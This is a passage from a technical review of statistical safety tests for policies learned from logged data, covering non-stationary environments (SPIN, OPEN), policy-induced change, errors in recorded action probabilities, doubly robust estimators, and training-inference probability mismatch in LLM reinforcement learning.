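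The adaptive threshold also targets the average error over all cases, counting each abstention as zero, whereas users care about the error rate among the answers they receive. If a system answers one case in five and gets half of those wrong, its average error is 10%, but half the answers users receive are wrong. Kotte found that the adaptive threshold missed even this easier target in 11 of the 16 runs across data sets.

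A third system, a monitor that keeps a running statistical test for each threshold, exceeded the ceiling in none of the 16. It answers only when the evidence so far certifies that answering is safe. On other data, where the ceiling was attainable, it answered 65% to 97% of the time, so it doesn't succeed merely by refusing everything. But it needs the correct answer for every case, including those on which the system abstained. Kotte proves that this requirement is unavoidable if the shift can be of any kind, because any method that sometimes answers, and learns about errors only in the answers it gives, can be made to exceed the ceiling more often than delta allows. In practice, someone would have to keep checking cases the system didn't answer.

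A natural refinement is to learn mostly from past prompts that resemble the current one. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested a rule of this type. It gives each past prompt a weight according to its similarity to the new prompt, and relies on the most recent prompts when nothing similar exists. The threshold also adapts after every case. They show that the long-run rate of violations stays close to the target whatever the weights are, because the adaptive step alone ensures it. After T cases, the average rate differs from the target α by at most

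(max{α, 1 − α} + γ) ÷ (Tγ)

where γ is the size of each adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.01, the difference is at most 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1 point after 10,000.

This guarantee requires no assumptions about the prompts, but it is much weaker than the safety test's. It applies only to the average over time, so a long run of safe cases can offset a burst of harmful ones. It also gives no assurance before deployment, because the system corrects itself only after errors occur. In experiments with questions and with toxic text, every adaptive method that Opoku and Banahene tried reached the long-run target. Weighting cases by similarity did not consistently improve on using a window of recent cases.

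Opoku and Banahene also derive a bound for the current prompt, which is closer to what a user of a safety test would want. With the target level held fixed, the chance of a violation is at most α plus a penalty that grows with the average distance between the current prompt and the past prompts in use. The system can measure that distance, but the penalty also depends on how quickly risk can change between similar prompts, and this constant is unknown. They therefore describe the result as a statement about how the penalty scales, not a certificate anyone could compute.

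## Environments that change over time

Adaptive thresholds adjust after errors occur, but a safety test must use past records to predict, before release, how a policy will perform later. Its proof assumes that each action in each situation will keep the average outcome it had in those records. This assumption fails in non-stationary environments, where responses or rewards change over time, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug, a robot's battery ages or a shopper's tastes follow the seasons.

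### Why past data alone guarantee nothing

Suppose the doctor choosing between treatments A and B could be in either of two worlds. In the first, the share of patients harmed by B stays at 3%. In the second, it is 3% through the last day of the log and 30% from the next day on. Both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, so any algorithm that reads only the log releases the candidate equally often in both. The safety test releases it nearly every time, even in the second world, where the jump puts the candidate's risk above the ceiling. To keep its failure rate at or below 5% in the second world, an algorithm would have to refuse the candidate at least 95% of the time in the first, where the candidate is safe.

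Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future performance could be anything between the best and the worst possible outcome, regardless of the data. Any guarantee about future performance therefore needs an assumption that limits how the environment can change.

### Limiting how fast the environment can change

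The standard model here is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state and the policy picks an action. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. Chandak and colleagues divide time into episodes, such as one day of insulin treatment, and let the MDP differ from one episode to the next. A policy's performance in an episode is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps receive most of the total weight.

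An obvious way to limit change is to cap how much the process can differ between consecutive episodes. Suppose that no expected reward changes by more than ε_R, and that the next-state probabilities after any state and action change by no more than ε_P in total. Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any policy then changes from one episode to the next by at most

L = γ × R_max × ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)² + ε_R ÷ (1 − γ)

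where R_max is the largest size a reward can have. Over m episodes the change is at most mL. A change in rewards adds up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which explains the second term. A change in the transitions does more damage, because the system has a new chance to go astray at every step and each departure can affect all the rewards that follow. This squares the factor.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and both ε_R and ε_P at 0.01, the bound gives these figures:

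| Discount factor | Possible range of performance | Largest change per episode under the bound | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 to 10 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.99 | −100 to 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 10,000 | 500% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rules out no level of performance after two episodes, even though the environment changes by only about 1% each time. The bound is far too pessimistic for many systems. For example, if every reward falls by 0.01 and the transitions change only between states with the same reward, performance falls by 1, a hundredth of what the bound allows.

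In other systems, however, performance does change by nearly that much. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a performance of 100. Adding a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives −1 forever changes the transition probabilities by 0.01 in total, and performance drops to about 34. A much smaller bound would therefore need further assumptions about the environment. Chandak and colleagues also give an example where the bound is exact, but it uses γ = 0, which removes the squared factor. *Tracking Drift* (2026) derives a bound of almost the same form for the value of the best available actions, so the difficulty is not specific to one proof.

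### SPIN: a safety test on a forecast

Chandak and colleagues instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, plus independent noise, and they test a forecast of that curve.

The doctor's case illustrates the benefit over an ordinary test. Suppose resistance to treatment B is spreading, and B's harm rate climbs steadily from 0% to 14% over the year of the log. The average is 7%, so the candidate's estimated risk is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.050. Adding the margin of 0.082 gives 0.132, which is below the ceiling, so the candidate passes the ordinary test and is released. Its risk on the day of release is already 0.092, and if the climb continues, it will exceed the ceiling about eight months later. A line fitted through the monthly estimates would have shown the risk rising toward the ceiling.

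The algorithm is called SPIN, for safe policy improvement in non-stationary settings. It starts from a policy that the user already trusts, such as a doctor's current prescription. Its goal is that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the policy it returns will perform no worse than the trusted one in the coming episodes. It works as follows:

1. SPIN splits the log into a training part and a test part. On the training part it searches for the candidate whose forecast performance has the highest lower confidence bound.
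2. For each past episode in the test part, it uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed. This gives one noisy number per episode.
3. It fits a curve to these numbers by least squares and extends the curve into the future. The curve is a constant plus a few sine and cosine waves, known as a Fourier basis. With the constant alone, the curve would be a flat line, which is the usual assumption that nothing changes.
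4. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's forecast and an upper bound on the trusted policy's forecast. Each bound gets half of delta.
5. If the candidate's lower bound is above the trusted policy's upper bound, the candidate takes over. Otherwise the trusted policy stays. SPIN then collects more data and starts again.

The trusted policy needs its own bound because its future performance is also unknown. A prescription that works today may work less well next month.

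The bounds in step 4 come from the wild bootstrap. SPIN has only one observed history, so it generates alternatives to estimate how much the forecast might vary. It takes the gap between each episode's estimate and the fitted curve, flips the gap's sign with probability one half, and adds it back to the curve. This produces an alternative history with the same underlying shape and the same amount of noise in each episode. SPIN then fits a new curve to that history and records the new forecast and its standard error. In the experiments, it did this 500 times per safety test and set the bounds from the spread of the results. SPIN keeps each gap with its own episode because importance weights make the noise very unequal across episodes, whereas a simpler bootstrap that shuffles the gaps assumes equal noise.

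Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches the chosen level as the number of past episodes goes to infinity, but their proof doesn't guarantee coverage for any finite log. SPIN is therefore quasi-Seldonian by the standard of Thomas and colleagues, even when the trend is smooth. SPIN also reuses its test data in later rounds. This narrows the intervals, but successive tests are no longer independent, and earlier test results have influenced which policy is in use. Chandak and colleagues consider the resulting error negligible compared with the error of assuming that nothing changes.

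### The danger of slow change

Chandak and colleagues' main experiment simulates a shop that recommends products to a user whose interest in each product follows a seasonal cycle. The trusted policy recommends products in proportion to their appeal at the start. They compared SPIN with an earlier Seldonian algorithm whose safety test averages over all past episodes, as if the environment were stationary. Both methods used half the data for the test and allowed a 5% rate of safety violations, where a violation means releasing a policy worse than the trusted one. A third method forecast trends but had no safety test. They ran each method ten times with each of 1,000 settings of its tuning parameters, at each speed of change.

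| | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations: test that assumes stationarity | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Violations: SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Violations: forecast without a test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Improvement: test that assumes stationarity | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Improvement: SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Forecasting without a test was the most dangerous option, so the forecast alone does not explain SPIN's success. SPIN still exceeded the 5% target at the two higher speeds. Each figure comes from around 10,000 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The excess is consistent with the interval being only approximately valid and with the experimenters including runs whose curves were too simple for the true trend. Other ways of splitting the data gave violation rates between 3.6% and 7.0% when the environment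 changed. When nothing changed, SPIN's caution reduced its improvement on the trusted policy from 0.85 to 0.62.

The test that assumed stationarity did worst when change was slowest, which Chandak and colleagues explain by the width of its confidence interval. Fast change makes the logged rewards fluctuate, which widens the interval, so the algorithm rarely finds enough evidence to replace the trusted policy. When change is slow, the estimates look consistent and the interval is narrow, but it surrounds an average that is already out of date. The smaller improvements at higher speeds fit this explanation, which also implies that recording more cases per day would make the problem worse, because the interval would narrow further around the same average.

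The result contradicts the common belief that slow change is harmless. However, the figures show only how often a worse policy was in use, not how much worse it was, so slow change may still have caused less total loss. Violations vanish when nothing changes, so the most dangerous speed of change must lie somewhere between zero and rapid, and it will differ between applications.

In a second experiment, a simulated diabetes patient's response to insulin swung between two known patterns, producing trends that SPIN's curves could not match exactly. SPIN's violation rate stayed near 5%, while the other algorithm was again unsafe. Average performance did not reveal this difference, because the unsafe algorithm sometimes released better policies than SPIN and sometimes harmful ones, so both achieved similar average improvements.

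### Jumps and recurring patterns

SPIN gives no guarantee if performance jumps, as it might when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. The curve also has a fixed number of waves however long the log becomes, so the trend has to keep some overall pattern, such as a yearly cycle. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, questioned this assumption. One was unsure what it implied about changes in transitions and rewards, and another asked how many real problems would satisfy it. Goodness-of-fit tests can check the curve against past data, but they can't rule out a jump after the log ends.

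If the dates of the jumps are known, older data can still be useful. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, consider environments that stay constant within each period and change between periods. A common approach is a sliding window, which pools the latest period with a few earlier ones. This gives more data but mixes in rewards that no longer apply. Liu and colleagues use the old data only to predict rewards. They then adjust the predictions with the latest data:

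estimate = average predicted reward + weighted average of the prediction errors in the latest period

If the old data make the predictions inaccurate, the second term removes most of the resulting bias, and the main drawback is a wider interval. In an experiment with film ratings from 24 periods of 60 days, sliding windows failed to give valid 95% intervals even with a single earlier period. The new estimator's intervals were valid, and narrower than those of the other valid methods. The theory again holds only for large samples, and the interval is for a policy's value in the current period. A safety test based on this interval could show that a candidate is safe now, but would need another assumption to cover the next jump.

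In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) use recurring patterns to forecast a policy's value without fitting a trend. To predict the value next December, for example, their estimator gives weight only to records from past Decembers. The user can choose a different time feature, such as the season, the day of the week or whether the day is a holiday, or let the method select one from the data. A separate model of rewards accounts for other differences between the past and future dates. They prove that the estimator is biased only if this model mispredicts how rewards differ between times that share the feature. A finer feature usually leaves smaller differences to model, but fewer records match it.

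Losing data makes a safety test harder to pass. If the doctor tested the candidate for one of eight equal seasons, only about 250 of the 2,000 records would match. The Hoeffding margin would rise from 0.082 to 0.232, which alone exceeds the ceiling of 0.15, so no candidate of this kind could pass.

In simulations, Shimizu and colleagues used one year's records to forecast the next. Their estimator followed the seasonal changes in a policy's value, while Prognosticator, the Fourier forecaster on which SPIN builds, sometimes made large errors. When the seasons explained little of the variation in rewards, all the methods performed about equally. On data from a video app, policies trained with the new method reached an average value of 1.67 in the following month, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for the best method that ignored change. But the standard deviations over ten runs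 were between about 0.3 and 0.6 for these three methods, so the ranking is uncertain. Shimizu and colleagues analyse bias, variance and average error but do not derive a confidence bound, so their work advances forecasting more than safety guarantees.

Limits set at design time can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a fixed constraint can become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, adjusts the constraints while the system runs, using a forecast of its circumstances. The method also makes the system behave more cautiously when it may not be able to adapt quickly enough. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, it led to fewer violations than fixed constraints.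 Tomashevskiy makes these claims conditional on how well the system recognises its circumstances, so the user must trust that recognition instead of the stability of conditions.

### Change that the policy itself causes

All the forecasts so far assume that the environment changes in the same way whatever policy is used. This is plausible for the seasons but often false for machines and people. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which slightly reduces all later rewards for both walking and running.

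Suppose each day of running cuts later rewards by 1%. From the 24th day, a robot that always runs gets less reward per day than one that has always walked, and after 48 days it has received less in total. But on any given day, whatever the condition of the motors, running still gets more reward than walking. A method that assumes the decline has an outside cause will therefore choose running every day and keep damaging the robot.

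Extending the trend in the log does not solve this. If the robot mostly walked while the log was recorded, its motors wore slowly and the log shows a gentle decline. A candidate policy that runs more often will wear the motors faster and cause a steeper decline. The error can be largest for policies that differ most from past practice, since they may also change the environment more. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the similar point that stronger policies may cause larger shifts as people and institutions adapt to them.

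Researchers in performative reinforcement learning model the environment's transitions and rewards as functions of the deployed policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods in this field retrain repeatedly until they reach a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it has produced. Stability does not imply safety or even good performance. In the robot example, running is stable because a worn robot still gets more reward by running. Walking is not stable, even though it yields more reward in the long run. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies how to reach stability, but without requiring a limit on how sharply the environment reacts to a new policy.

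Chandak and colleagues address the forecasting problem with an algorithm they call OPEN. It allows performance to change but assumes that the way it changes stays fixed. In the basic version, the next episode's performance depends only on the current performance and on which policy is running now. The algorithm has four steps:

1. OPEN uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past episode, as SPIN does.
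2. It applies importance weights a second time, to pairs of consecutive episodes. A pair counts for more if the candidate would have been likely to take the actions in the earlier episode. This shows how performance changes when the candidate is the one causing the wear.
3. It fits a rule that predicts the next performance from the current one, after first reducing the noise in the current one.
4. It applies the rule repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

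The noise reduction in step 3 is essential because noise in the input to a regression pulls the estimated slope towards zero, and more data do not remove this bias. If the average square of the noise is nine times that of the signal, the slope shrinks to a tenth of its true value. OPEN therefore predicts each episode's performance from the estimate for the previous episode, and uses that prediction as the input. The earlier estimate serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it is related to the current performance but uncorrelated with the noise in the current estimate.

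Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the toy robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, air ambulances that wear out, and the changing diabetes patient. Its forecasts were generally more accurate than those of a method that ignored change and of one that allowed only for outside causes. OPEN beat both even for the diabetes patient, where the actions had no effect on the change. When change was fast, however, its forecasts sometimes varied widely, partly because of the double weighting. In the earlier example, the weight could reach 59,049 for one ten-decision episode and about 3.5 billion for a pair of them.

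OPEN's assumption also fails if damage builds up without any visible effect. A motor can degrade for months while the robot performs normally, then break. Past performance gives no warning, so neither OPEN nor a method that fits a smooth trend to it would predict the failure.

More importantly for safety, OPEN produces only a single estimate, with no confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". Someone whose policy changes its own environment may therefore have to choose between a test that gives a confidence interval but assumes the environment doesn't change, and a forecast that allows for change but gives no interval.

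## Action probabilities that are unknown or wrongly recorded

SPIN, the forecasting safety test of Chandak and colleagues, divides by the logged action probabilities, as the basic safety test does. If those probabilities are wrong, the estimate is biased even when the population and environment never change, and the test's margin does not account for this bias.

### The size and direction of the bias

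Write β for the true probability of an action and β̂ for the recorded one. For cases in situation x, the expected weighted cost is now

Σₖ β(k|x) × [π(k|x) ÷ β̂(k|x)] × c(k, x)

The two probabilities no longer cancel. Subtracting the candidate's true risk leaves

bias = Σₖ π(k|x) × c(k, x) × [β(k|x) ÷ β̂(k|x) − 1]

An action whose recorded probability is too high gets too little weight. In a safety test, the dangerous mistake is therefore to overstate how often the behaviour policy took a harmful action. Understating it makes the test reject safe policies.

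Take the doctor from the running example, in the version where treatment B harms 30% of patients and the candidate's true risk is 0.188. The log says that the doctor gave B with probability 0.2, but the true figure was 0.05. About 100 of the 2,000 patients got B, not 400, and about 30 of them came to harm. The test still gives each of them a weight of 3, so the expected estimate is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 3 × 0.30 = 0.0545

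Adding the margin of 0.082 gives a bound of 0.137, below the ceiling of 0.15. The algorithm releases this unsafe candidate in about 95% of runs, although the user allowed that in at most 5%.

| True probability of B (the log says 0.2) | Expected estimate | Expected bound, 2,000 cases | Expected bound, 200,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.188 | 0.270, no solution | 0.196, no solution |
| 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.226, no solution | 0.152, no solution |
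| 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.181, no solution | 0.107, release |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.137, release | 0.063, release |

As with slow change, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. When the true probability is 0.10, the test happens to reject the candidate with the small log because the margin is wide, but accepts it with the larger log.

The faulty record also hides how little information the log contains about B. With the correct propensity, a patient who got B would have a weight of 12 and the margin would be 0.328, more than twice the ceiling. A test on 2,000 cases would then have to reject this candidate, however few patients were harmed.

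### Errors that multiply over an episode

When a case involves several decisions, its weight is a product over those decisions, so errors in the recorded probabilities multiply. If the recorded probability of B were four times the true one at each of ten visits, the weight for a course of ten B treatments would be too small by a factor of about a million.

Much smaller errors also compound over many decisions. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds this effect for scores that are never negative. If every assumed propensity is within a fraction ε of the true one, then after H decisions the expected estimate can exceed the true value by at most a fraction (1 ÷ (1 − ε))ᴴ − 1, or fall below it by at most a fraction 1 − (1 ÷ (1 + ε))ᴴ. If ε is 10%, the expected estimate can be up to 187% too high or 61% too low after ten decisions. After thirty, it can be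 up to 94% too low, so a true risk of 0.188 could be estimated at 0.011 on average.

The same paper shows that the bias can actually grow exponentially, by constructing a tree of two-way choices where only one path earns a reward. This requires every error along the path to be in the same direction, and in real data many would cancel. But in the paper's simulation, which has 15 moves across a map and five possible actions, an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimate of the policy's value wrong by more than 50%.

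### How a log comes to be wrong

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning from trial and error, warns that logging often goes wrong. Software may record the wrong probability, or business rules may override the action that the policy chose, while the log pairs the final action with the original probability.

Such an override could produce the doctor's faulty log. Suppose the hospital's software picks B with probability 0.2, and the pharmacy replaces three in four of those prescriptions with A. Patients receive B with probability 0.05, but the log records 0.2. The hospital can fix this by recording the software's original choice and its probability at the moment of choice. The estimate is then of the candidate's performance with the pharmacy's rule still in force, which is what the hospital needs if it intends to keep the rule.

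*Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) requires the log to hold the probability that the system actually passed to its randomising device. A figure recomputed later from a newer version of the policy does not meet this requirement. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) suggests storing the random seed with every decision, so that an auditor can replay each draw and check that the recorded probabilities lead to the recorded action. In the hospital, a replay would expose the pharmacy's overrides.

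### The average weight should be 1

A simpler check needs neither seeds nor outcomes. If the propensities are right, the expected importance weight is

Σₖ β(k|x) × [π(k|x) ÷ β(k|x)] = Σₖ π(k|x) = 1

In the doctor's faulty log, the average weight is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.625. With 2,000 cases and a correct log, chance would move the average only about 0.02 from 1, so chance can't explain 0.625. The *training inference mismatch* documentation page for Swift, a library that trains language models, lists the average weight among the figures to monitor and gives its ideal value as 1.0.

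The search-engine paper describes two related tests, each applied to one action at a time. The arithmetic mean test compares the number of times an action occurs with the number expected from the logged propensities. In this example, B occurs about 100 times instead of the expected 400. The harmonic mean test adds up 1 ÷ propensity over the cases where the action occurred. The total should be close to the number of cases in the log, but for B it is 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 instead of 2,000.

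Counting a particular action is harder when the available actions differ from case to case, as they do in the log of banner advertisements used in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016). The paper relies on the average weight instead, and claims only that such diagnostics detect some systematic biases.

That caution is justified, because errors in the log can cancel. Suppose half the doctor's patients are severely ill. The log records a 0.2 probability of B for every patient, but the doctor really gave B to 5% of the severe cases and 35% of the mild ones. The average weight is 0.625 among severe cases and 1.375 among mild ones, so it is 1 over the whole log. If B harms 60% of severe patients and no mild ones, the candidate's true risk is still 0.188, but the expected estimate is 0.053 and the candidate passes. Computing the average separately for each group would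 reveal the error. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference* likewise concludes that comparing actions with logged probabilities can catch severe faults but can't certify that a log is correct.

### Propensities that nobody recorded

Hospital records usually list the treatment a patient received but not the probability that staff would choose it. Analysts have to estimate these probabilities, called propensities, typically with a model that predicts the treatment from the patient's condition. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, did this for patients of a Boston hospital who received potassium through a drip. They summarised each patient's condition in 20 numbers for every four hours of the stay and trained models to imitate how the staff chose among five doses.

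The simplest average-weight check is useless when the propensities are estimated. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) points out that if analysts define the propensities as the frequencies in the log, the two must match. The weights then average 1 for every candidate, even if the people who chose the actions had reasons that the log omits.

However, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that propensities estimated from the same data often give a more accurate result than the true ones. In the doctor's example, suppose the log correctly records B's probability as 0.2, but by chance 440 patients got B instead of 400. Weights based on 0.2 then count B too heavily. Weights based on the observed share, 0.22, correct for this, leaving only the chance variation in outcomes. When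 B harms 30% of patients, this cuts the standard error from 0.0159 to 0.0138, as much as a third more data would.

Counting would correct the error in the faulty log, since the observed share of B would be close to 0.05, but this works because the doctor's example has only one kind of patient. With 20 measurements per patient, no two patients are alike, so the propensities have to be estimated with a model and are only as accurate as that model. The margin is also no longer exact, as with weighted importance sampling, because every weight now depends on all the cases. Estimating the propensities from separate data would make the weights independent again, but Hanna and colleagues found that this often gives a less accurate result than using the same data.

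### What a small error does to an interval

Mandyam and colleagues tested how wrong action probabilities affect two kinds of 95% interval they developed for a policy's value, both of which combine real records with simulated ones. CP-Gen gives an interval for a chosen starting state, and DR-PPI gives one for the average over all starting states. In a simulated shop that reorders stock over 20 steps, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 1/11, or about 0.09. They gave their methods probabilities that were too high for five actions and too low for another five, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value in 50 trials.

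| Error in each probability | Relative error | DR-PPI | CP-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 94% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 22% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 72% | 80% |

Once the error reached 0.01, coverage dropped to 90% for DR-PPI and 84% for CP-Gen. DR-PPI's result could still be chance, because a method with true coverage of 95% would do that badly in about one in ten sets of 50 trials. CP-Gen's is unlikely to be, since such a method would do that badly in only about three sets in a thousand. Mandyam and colleagues describe their methods as robust to small errors and call 0.03 a very large one, which is fair because the worst-case bound would allow far more damage over 20 steps. But the intervals were also very wide. DR-PPI's averaged about 1,950 wide for a value of about −430, and with the largest error they still missed the true value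 in more than a quarter of trials. The true value can lie above or below an interval that misses it, so not every miss would have led a safety test to release a bad policy.

### Doubly robust estimates

A common defence is to add a second source of information, a model that predicts the harm of each action, and to use the weights only to correct its errors, as Liu and colleagues did for changing environments. If ĉ is the predicted harm, the bias becomes

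Σₖ π(k|x) × [c(k, x) − ĉ(k, x)] × [β(k|x) ÷ β̂(k|x) − 1]

The estimator's bias is a product of two errors, so it vanishes if either the predictions or the propensities are right. This property is called double robustness. Suppose the doctor's log is wrong as before, and the model predicts that B harms 25% of patients instead of 30%. The expected estimate is then 0.166, much closer to the true 0.188 than the 0.0545 from weighting alone.

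Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, developed a doubly robust estimator for logs with no propensities. With enough data, its estimate approaches the true value if either the propensity model or the outcome model has the right form. If the propensity model does, no other estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance in large samples. But their formula for that variance, which a confidence interval would need, assumes that the propensity model is right. They also note that a correct outcome model is hard to obtain in many problems. In practice, then, the accuracy of the estimate often still depends on the propensity model.

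A valid confidence interval also requires more than an estimate that converges to the true value. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, show that with known propensities a doubly robust estimate is unbiased, and that it supports a standard large-sample interval as long as the outcome model gradually improves, however slowly. With estimated propensities, they need further conditions on how fast the models improve, because the bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so this product has to shrink faster than that, or the bias will eventually dominate. The product shrinks fast enough if, for example, each error shrinks faster than n to the power −1/4, but no one can determine these rates from a single log.

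Conformal methods also lose their exactness. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) constructs intervals for the outcome of an individual case under a new policy. If the behaviour policy is known, as in a randomised trial, the coverage holds at any sample size. If analysts have to estimate the policy, the coverage is only approximate and improves as the estimate converges on the truth. By the standard of Thomas and colleagues, a safety test that uses estimated action probabilities is therefore quasi-Seldonian at best.

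Double robustness gives no assurance when both models are wrong. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately corrupted the propensities by blending each one with an equal chance for every action. In the doctor's case, giving the equal chance a weight of one third would turn 0.05 into 0.2. The largest calibration errors occurred when the outcome model was also inaccurate. Both models could plausibly be wrong in practice too, because analysts usually fit them to the same records, with the same gaps.

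### Behaviour policies with no randomness

Some logs contain no propensities because the behaviour policy never randomised. For example, a website may show every visitor of a given type the same advertisement. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) proposes using changes in such policies over time. If the site showed one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, to equal numbers of visitors, the two-day log looks as if the site had chosen between them with probability one half. Kallus and colleagues' results allow a similar approach when several decision makers, such as doctors, follow different rules. Analysts can use the average of the doctors' policies as the propensity, and knowing which doctor treated which patient would not reduce the lowest achievable variance.

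This replaces the missing randomness with the assumption that Monday's visitors are interchangeable with Tuesday's, or one doctor's patients with another's. A hospital that gave treatment A until June and treatment B from July would blame B for any harm caused by a summer heatwave. If the policy never changed, the log has no data on the alternatives.

The 2010 method also sets a floor on the estimated probabilities to prevent huge weights, which makes rare actions count for less. The resulting estimate is cautious when the scores measure benefits but too low when they measure harms. If B's true probability is 0.05 and the floor is 0.2, B's weight falls from 12 to 3 and the expected estimate of harm falls from 0.188 to 0.053. The user can avoid this by scoring the patients who stay well and bounding their share from below. With the same floor, the expected estimate is then that 50% stay well,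 which implies a risk of 0.50, and the candidate fails the test.

### Language models that disagree with themselves

A language model's propensities can be recorded wrongly even though the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) before it draws one. Developers usually run reinforcement learning with two programs, an inference engine that writes the replies and a training engine that computes the updates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that two widely used programs, vLLM for inference and FSDP for training, assign different probabilities to the same tokens even when both run the same model.

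One cause is rounding, which differs between the training and inference engines because they add up long lists of numbers in different orders. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the average discrepancy is small but the largest ones approach 1.0 in log probability, a factor of about 2.7. To isolate the effect, the researchers built an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. After an initial improvement, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the ordinary engine, but it kept rising with the matching engine and reached 0.753.

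Discrepancies are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses, and so change the whole calculation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that reweighting by the exact ratio of the two probabilities removes the bias for each token but is impractical, because a few extreme ratios dominate. The paper's bound on the squared error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as without any. Yu, Zhao and colleagues therefore cap the ratios, which reintroduces some bias. That is acceptable in training, where the aim is a better model, but a safety test that capped its weights would need a bound that accounts for the bias.

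Other causes are plain recording errors, of the kind that the bandit textbook describes. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list several:

- With top-p sampling, the engine discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest, but it may report the probabilities from before the cut. If the remaining tokens hold 90% of the probability, every reported figure is 10% too low.
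- If the engine passes on text instead of token numbers, the trainer may split the text into different tokens.
- The engine may still be running an older version of the model than the trainer assumes.

In experiments on arithmetic puzzles, a small model solved 8.2% of them before training and 46.5% after training with matched engines. It solved 26.4% when the engine used coarser 8-bit numbers and 0.2% when the engine used an outdated model. Importance weights raised these scores to 43.2% and 20.9%, recovering most of the loss from the coarser numbers but less than half of the loss from the outdated model.

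All of these results concern training, and none of the studies ran a held-out safety test. A test that reused logged replies would be more sensitive to errors in the recorded probabilities, because the weight of a whole reply is the product over its tokens. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 tokens. The test of Chittepu and colleagues avoids this problem by using new replies from the candidate. But if a company tests a model on one engine and serves it to users on another, perhaps with lower-precision numbers to save money, it deploys a slightly different policy from the one that passed.

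Unlike a hospital, a company can largely remove this error at its source. Li and colleagues recommend that the engine report the distribution it actually sampled from, along with the exact tokens. Using matching arithmetic also removes the rounding differences, but slows generation.

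## Actions and situations the data do not cover

Correctly recorded propensities don't help with an action that the behaviour policy never took, because the log has no cases of it to reweight. The proof rules this out by assuming coverage, which means that β(k|x) > 0 wherever π(k|x) > 0. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this condition full support. It applies to pairs of situation and action, so if doctors gave treatment C only to young patients, the log doesn't cover a candidate policy that would also give it to old ones.

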